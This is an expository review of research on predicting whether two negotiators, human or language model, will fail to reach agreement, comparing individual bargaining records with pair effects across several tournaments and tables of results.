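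Forecasts based on what people would accept can also differ considerably from forecasts based on what they ask for, even when the participants are the same. *The impact of reimbursement negotiations on cost and availability of new pharmaceuticals* used an online experiment in which people acted as drug regulators and sellers. A computer then paired their recorded choices at random 500 times. In 39 percent of pairs, the most the regulator would pay was less than the least the seller would take, so no deal was possible. About 62 percent of pairs failed to agree based on the offers they actually made. More than a third of the pairs that could have agreed failed to because at least one side demanded too much.

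### How much belongs to the pair

Forecasts from each person's own record work best when people bargain in much the same way with everyone. Round-robin studies can measure this consistency. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes one by the psychologist Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues. Nearly 150 business students in groups of four or five negotiated a different case with each partner, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 percent of the variation in their scores.

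Each pair met only once, so the other 54 percent includes luck and differences between the cases as well as pair effects. Having the same people negotiate the same case again wouldn't solve this, because they would remember the first result.

Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) recruited twins to get around this problem in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*. While one twin negotiated with a series of counterparts, the other negotiated elsewhere with those counterparts' twins. Each pair could then be compared with a similar pair that had no memory of its negotiation. Suppose Anna usually gets 5 points more than average, but gets 12 more from Ben, who usually gives up no more than anyone else. If Anna's twin also gets about 12 more from Ben's twin, the extra 7 points probably reflect how two such people bargain together rather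 than luck.

In these negotiations over dividing a fixed amount, pair effects explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. Individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in negotiators' subjective impressions as pair effects did. The design may well underestimate pair effects, because it detects them only if both stand-ins behave like the original negotiators, and twins don't bargain identically. Language models are easier to study this way because a tester can run the same two models again with no memory of their earlier games.

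A large pair effect on the split makes it harder to predict who will get the better deal. Its effect on predicting disagreement is less clear, because the two sides' pair effects in demands may cancel out. The twin study measured what negotiators obtained, which can't distinguish one side's demands from the other side's concessions.

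## What cross-play between AI models shows

Many research groups have run tournaments between language models, but none seems to have published the most direct test of the method, which is to forecast disagreement from each model's own demands and then compare the forecasts with what the pairs did. Head-to-head results go back at least to 2024, when Davidson and colleagues had language models negotiate several issues with each other. The much larger tournaments of 2026 give indirect evidence, mainly about how much a result depends on which two models are paired.

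### A demand game between 16 models

The closest game to the one in this forecasting problem is in Affonso's tournament. Two models divided 100 tokens under Nash's rules for ten rounds, and from the second round on, each prompt listed all earlier demands and payoffs. The design has five games for each of the 120 pairs, or 600 cross-play games in total.

The models' average demands in cross-play ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the pie. Affonso reports no disagreement rates, and the averages put only loose limits on them. Two models that each average 32 percent might never disagree, but if their demands are independent, the bound for two agents with the same distribution allows disagreement in up to 54 percent of rounds. Two models that each average 51 percent would always disagree if each always asked for exactly that share, but only 4 percent of the time if each asked for 50 percent in 98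 rounds out of 100 and the whole pie in the other two.

Affonso concludes that a model's general cooperativeness can't replace its demand record in a forecast, because average demands stayed in the same narrow range however often a model cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. This conclusion needs some care because the Claude models that cooperated about 70 percent of the time played only against scripts, so the most cooperative model in cross-play was Gemini 3 Flash, at 57 percent. The paper also describes Anthropic's models as demanding 32 to 41 percent and OpenAI's newest models, which cooperated least, as demanding more. Cooperation and demands therefore seem somewhat related, at least between developers, but the relationship is far too weak to replace a record of demands.

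The full data are public, and they would allow a real test. In the first round there is no history, and the prompt contains nothing about which model is on the other side, so a model can't suit its demand to its counterpart. The test would go as follows:

1. Take each model's first-round demands from cross-play, 75 in all.
2. For each pair, set aside the five games they played together, which leaves 70 demands per model.
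3. Recombine the two sets of 70 demands to get the forecast.
4. Compare this forecast with the pair's own five first rounds.

Five games say almost nothing about one pair, but the 600 first rounds together would pin down the average well. If the true rate were 30 percent, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 2 points. The forecast ought to pass. If it didn't, the likely culprits would be dull ones, such as a developer updating a model halfway through, or missing games. (The plan for the 16 models called for 54,560 trials across all games, but the whole dataset has 51,906, so some pairings may have fewer than five.)

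Forecasts based on first-round demands can fail in later rounds for two reasons. Models may change their demands as the game goes on, whoever they are playing, or they may adapt their demands to the particular counterpart. To separate the two, a tester could make a new forecast for round ten from the round-ten demands alone. That forecast would account for any general change over time, so any remaining systematic error would come from demands that the two models had adapted to each other.

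Each pair plays five games of ten rounds. A pair that gets stuck in round two may stay stuck until the end of the game, so each game counts as one observation, and the 50 rounds give only five per pair.

### Rigid and responsive models

Whether the later rounds would break the forecast depends on how much the models respond, and Affonso measured this in the cooperation games. These are the percentages of rounds in which some of the 16 models cooperated after the other player had cooperated or defected in the previous round:

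| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 Nano is close to a rigid agent, so its record would predict its play against almost any opponent. Gemini 3 Flash adapts to its opponent, so its overall cooperation rate of 57 percent is close to its actual rate in hardly any of its pairings. If Gemini 3 Flash's choice depended only on the other player's last move, it would cooperate with GPT-5 Nano in about 1 percent of rounds after the first.

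*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports the same kind of collapse in a smaller experiment. Its four models also played each other, in all 12 ordered pairings and ten times per condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with one another. Each of them ended up in mutual defection when paired with the smallest model, which usually defected. A forecast from self-play would have been right for every pairing except those with the smallest model.

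A player in the prisoner's dilemma has a good reason to copy a defector, but in the demand game the best reply to a high demand is a low one, so the same responsiveness could produce agreement instead of conflict. This would depend on whether the model is protecting its own payoff or punishing the other side, and we can't distinguish the two from the cooperation figures.

Another experiment measured agents alone and then in pairs, which is nearly the design a forecaster needs. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 800 agents with different personas first chose alone how much risk to take while foraging, on a nine-step scale, and then chose with a partner. The outcome depended on the average of the two choices. The more cautious partner usually became bolder and the bolder one more cautious, as happened with 764 people. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since an agent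 may have looked unusually bold in the first phase partly because it happened to make a run of bold choices.

The agents therefore behaved differently when paired than they did alone, but this need not make a disagreement forecast wrong. If their demands move towards each other by equal amounts, the total demanded stays the same, so the change matters only when one agent's demand moves further than the other's.

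### Holders and askers

The next question is how much of a result belongs to each agent and how much to the combination. Sadab and colleagues designed their tournament to measure this. In each game a requester tried to raise money from a holder who had \$100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The 15 agents played 1,049 games, and every agent met every other in both roles. The variance in the share of the money that changed hands divides up like this:

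| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Who holds the money | 46.7% |
| Who asks for it | 2.1% |
| The particular matchup | 3.0% |
| Differences between games of the same matchup | about 48% |

Almost half of the variance is luck, which no forecast could predict. Of the part that differs consistently between matchups, the two agents' general tendencies account for about 94 percent. The amounts transferred had a standard deviation of roughly \$32, so a matchup effect that accounts for 3 percent of the variance typically shifts the amount by \$5 to \$6. Someone who knew how much a holder usually gives and how much a requester usually gets could predict a new matchup's average to within about that much. This is very promising for forecasts based on individual records, if it carries over to other games.

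The favorable result comes partly from five extreme agents. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two models the experimenters had trained to persuade gave away a great deal. Excluding these five lowers the holder's share of the variance to 22.3 percent and raises the requester's to 4.3 percent. When agents are more alike, a small matchup effect is larger relative to the differences between them.

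Sadab and colleagues also came close to testing a forecast on fresh games. They measured how often each holder refused the opening request in half of its games, and how much it gave away in the other half. Refusing more often was strongly associated with giving away less (rank correlation −0.75). A line fitted to the other 14 agents predicted an agent's losses from its first-turn refusals with an average error of 14.6 percentage points, so these refusals are informative but not a precise predictor.

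In a small pair-by-pair test, the experimenters trained one copy of a small model to request money and another to hold on to it. Against the untrained holder, the untrained requester got 90.6 percent of the money and the trained requester got 99.0 percent, an improvement of 8.4 points. The untrained requester got nothing from the trained holder. Adding 8.4 points to that zero gives a forecast of 8.4 percent for the two trained copies. The actual transfer was 2.1 percent, so the forecast was too high but correctly predicted a small transfer.

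These results provide little evidence about mutual demands, because the holder in the extraction game can answer a request for \$50 with \$5, or with nothing, and keep the rest. In the demand game, a request for 50 that meets a demand of 60 leaves both players with nothing, so each has to consider what the other will demand. The holder doesn't have to, so it lacks the main reason to treat one requester differently from another. The holder gave nothing in 47 percent of the games. A holder that always gives nothing can't show a matchup effect, however it might behave in a game where refusing could lose it money.

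### When nearly every pair agrees

Disagreement is too rare in tournaments of ordinary negotiations to test forecasts well. Liang and Xu found that their nine models reached agreement in 98.9 percent of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations, which leaves only about 108 failures. A forecaster who gave every pair a 1.1 percent chance of disagreement would appear very accurate without knowing anything about the pairs.

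Suppose half of the pairs never disagree and the other half disagree 2.2 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew which pairs were which would have a Brier score about 1 percent better than one who forecast 1.1 percent for every pair. The differences are also hard to detect. Telling a pair that disagrees 1 percent of the time from one that disagrees 2 percent of the time takes about 2,300 games per pair, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

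The models usually reached agreement, but their initial demands still conflicted, which prolonged the negotiations. They lasted 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay eliminated 21 to 34 percent of the achievable gains. For agents like these, forecasting the number of rounds might be more useful than forecasting the rare breakdown.

The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of their negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the mid-range models and none for the flagships. If the weakest models had refused those contracts, their agreement rate would have been lower. Upgrading to a better model could therefore increase disagreement, and a record made before the upgrade would not show this.

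How experimenters choose models can raise the agreement rate further. Zhu and colleagues started PieArena with 326 models and kept 13, partly by checking that each could close a deal with a copy of itself and walk away when no deal was possible. This screening makes sense for a benchmark of negotiating skill, but it removes many of the models that a disagreement forecast would most need to identify.

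Their ranking method also hides disagreement. It gives each model $i$ a single skill $\theta_i$ and predicts the difference between two models' shares of the pie from

$$(\theta_i - \theta_j) + \text{first-speaker effect} + \text{role effect}.$$

The method has no term for the particular pair, so it treats anything special about a matchup as noise. It also uses only the difference between the two agents' shares. If a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides, that difference is zero, the same as after an equal split. The method can therefore rank agents well by who gets more without showing which ones fail to agree.

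Failures don't always come from clashing demands, either. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models one at a time in a small market, where each competed with three programs on its own side for the same four counterparts. An agent in that market might end the day without a deal because a rival made a better offer, so its match rate would be a poor measure of how often its demands were too high.

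### Disagreement pair by pair

The most useful published results come from Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models, all old by now, haggled over goods from Craigslist and Amazon, each as buyer and as seller against every model including itself. Each side had a private limit, the seller named the first price, and they had ten rounds. All 25 pairings went through the same 400 listings where a deal was possible. These are the percentages that ended without one:

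| Buyer | Seller o3 | Seller GPT-4.1 | Seller Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seller DeepSeek-V3 | Seller Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
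| Average | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 6.1 |

With 400 negotiations each, a rate near 6 percent has a standard error of 1.2 points, so most of the large differences are real.

We can use the table to test a simple rule that a forecast ought to beat, but not the independence forecast, because the table doesn't contain anyone's demands. The rule adds the buyer's average disagreement rate to the seller's and subtracts the overall average. For GPT-4.1 buying from Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives $6.0 + 8.3 - 6.1 = 8.2$ percent, and the actual rate was 7.7 percent.

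For a fair test, each of the 25 rates must be predicted from the other 24. The rule then has a typical error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.1 for predicting the average of the other pairings. It removes about half of the squared error, which is useful but not enough to replace playing the pairs.

Fitted to the whole table, the rule leaves 21 percent of the variation between pairings unexplained, while chance alone would leave about 4 percent. Most of the excess comes from DeepSeek-V3 as a buyer. The rule predicts that it will fail to reach a deal with o3 in 3.9 percent of negotiations, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7.9 percent and with its own copy in 7.5 percent. The actual rates were 8.5, 12.5 and 3.0 percent. Without DeepSeek-V3 as a buyer, the unexplained share drops to between 6 and 7 percent, and the typical error in predicting one rate from the others to about 2 percentage points. Leaving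 out the worst case after seeing the results makes the rule look more accurate than it is, but the improvement suggests that pair effects may be concentrated in a few agents and that a tester might find them by running a few pairs for each agent.

The table is consistent with DeepSeek-V3 either responding to its counterparts or just having an unusual distribution of demands. DeepSeek-V3 fails less often than GPT-4.1 when buying from DeepSeek-V3 but more often when buying from o3, so a single toughness number for each buyer can't explain both results. Differences in the buyers' full demand distributions could. For example, a buyer that always demands 50 clashes only with sellers that ask for more than half, while a buyer that makes rare extreme demands clashes about equally often with every seller.

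DeepSeek-V3 looks a bit like the first of these buyers. Its failures are mostly with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two sellers that took the largest shares of the gains (77 and 73 percent on average, while the other three took 50 to 58). A fairly firm minimum would produce this pattern. The least that each buyer would accept might have predicted it where the average rates didn't, but nobody recorded that information.

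Forecasts based on opening prices would have been much worse. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. For a Craigslist item with a typical cost, o3's average opening was above the most that any buyer in the experiment could pay. Treating openings as demands would predict almost constant failure for o3, but it had the lowest failure rate of the five sellers. DeepSeek-V3 had the most modest openings and the second-highest failure rate. The outcome depended on what sellers did after opening, and o3 conceded faster than any other seller.

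The models' solo records predicted how they divided the gains almost perfectly, but predicted whether they agreed much less well. The same additive rule, applied to the buyer's share, leaves only about 1.5 percent of the variation between pairings unexplained. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly as a buyer against every model, and every model did badly when buying from o3. In the twin study of human negotiators, by contrast, pair effects explained more of the economic results than individual differences did.

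### Copies, relatives and strangers

Models may reach agreement more easily with copies of themselves. The average failure rate was 4.6 percent in the five self-pairings and 6.5 percent in the other 20 pairings. The mix of models in each group doesn't fully explain this difference, because self-pairings also failed about 1.5 points less often than the additive rule predicts. This is only weak evidence, since there were just five models and DeepSeek-V3 accounts for more than half of the 1.5-point gap.

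*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports a broader version of this pattern. The older models it tested generally closed more deals with opponents from the same series, with GPT-4o-mini as the exception. If this were common, forecasts from pooled records would overestimate disagreement between models from the same series and underestimate it between models from different series. The results of Bergemann and colleagues support the pattern only for exact copies. The two Gemini models failed to agree with each other slightly more often than the additive rule predicts, in both directions, and the two OpenAI models failed about as often as it predicts.

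The counterpart had a far stronger effect in the negotiations that should have failed. Bergemann and colleagues added 200 listings per pairing where the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal meant a loss for somebody. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of these negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5 percent. Their averages over all five buyers were 2.3, 1.9 and 0.7 percent, exactly one fifth of those figures, so these three sellers never sold at a loss to the other four buyers.

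GPT-4.1's solo record is clearly misleading here. A tester who played GPT-4.1 against a panel without o3 would have recorded 800 impossible negotiations and no sales below its limit, and would have concluded with some confidence that it never goes below that limit. In this case, the tester would have predicted too much disagreement, because o3 got agreements that shouldn't have been possible.

### Carrying a record to a new opponent

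Most of the models in these tournaments are competent and agree nearly all the time, so they give a forecast little to work with. A second experiment by Bergemann and colleagues has more variety. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and trained them in two stages. The first stage taught the models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, and the second rewarded them for results against GPT-4.1. They then tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which had played no part in the training. These are the failure rates, in percent, where a deal was possible:

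| Version | Buying from GPT-4.1 | Buying from o3-mini | Selling to GPT-4.1 | Selling to o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 30.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 29.8 |
| 8B, after imitation | 13.8 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 43.5 |
| 8B, after rewards | 30.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| 14B, untrained | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 14B, after imitation | 28.3 | 35.8 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 14B, after rewards | 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

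A version's rate against GPT-4.1 predicts its rate against o3-mini fairly well. The versions rank in nearly the same order against both opponents, and all 12 rates are higher against o3-mini, by about 6 points on average. Adding 6 points to the GPT-4.1 rate gives a forecast that is typically off by about 4 points, across rates that range from under 5 to 59 percent. The 6-point figure comes from the same table, so a real forecaster would have to estimate it from a few games between o3-mini and other models, as in the correction that adds an average shift for each counterpart.

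This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model's tendency to disagree can come from the model itself and not just from the pairing. But it covers only two opponents, both made by OpenAI, and it is based on outcomes rather than demands.

The same table shows that further training can greatly change how a model bargains. When Qwen3-14B sold to GPT-4.1, it failed in 3 percent of negotiations before training, 51 percent after learning to imitate a tougher bargainer, and 1 percent after the second stage. Training on persuasive conversations had a similarly large effect in the tournament of Sadab and colleagues, where it raised the share that Qwen3-8B gave away as a holder from 12 to 84 percent. A company that fine-tunes a model before using it would need a new record, even if the developer's version had an excellent one.
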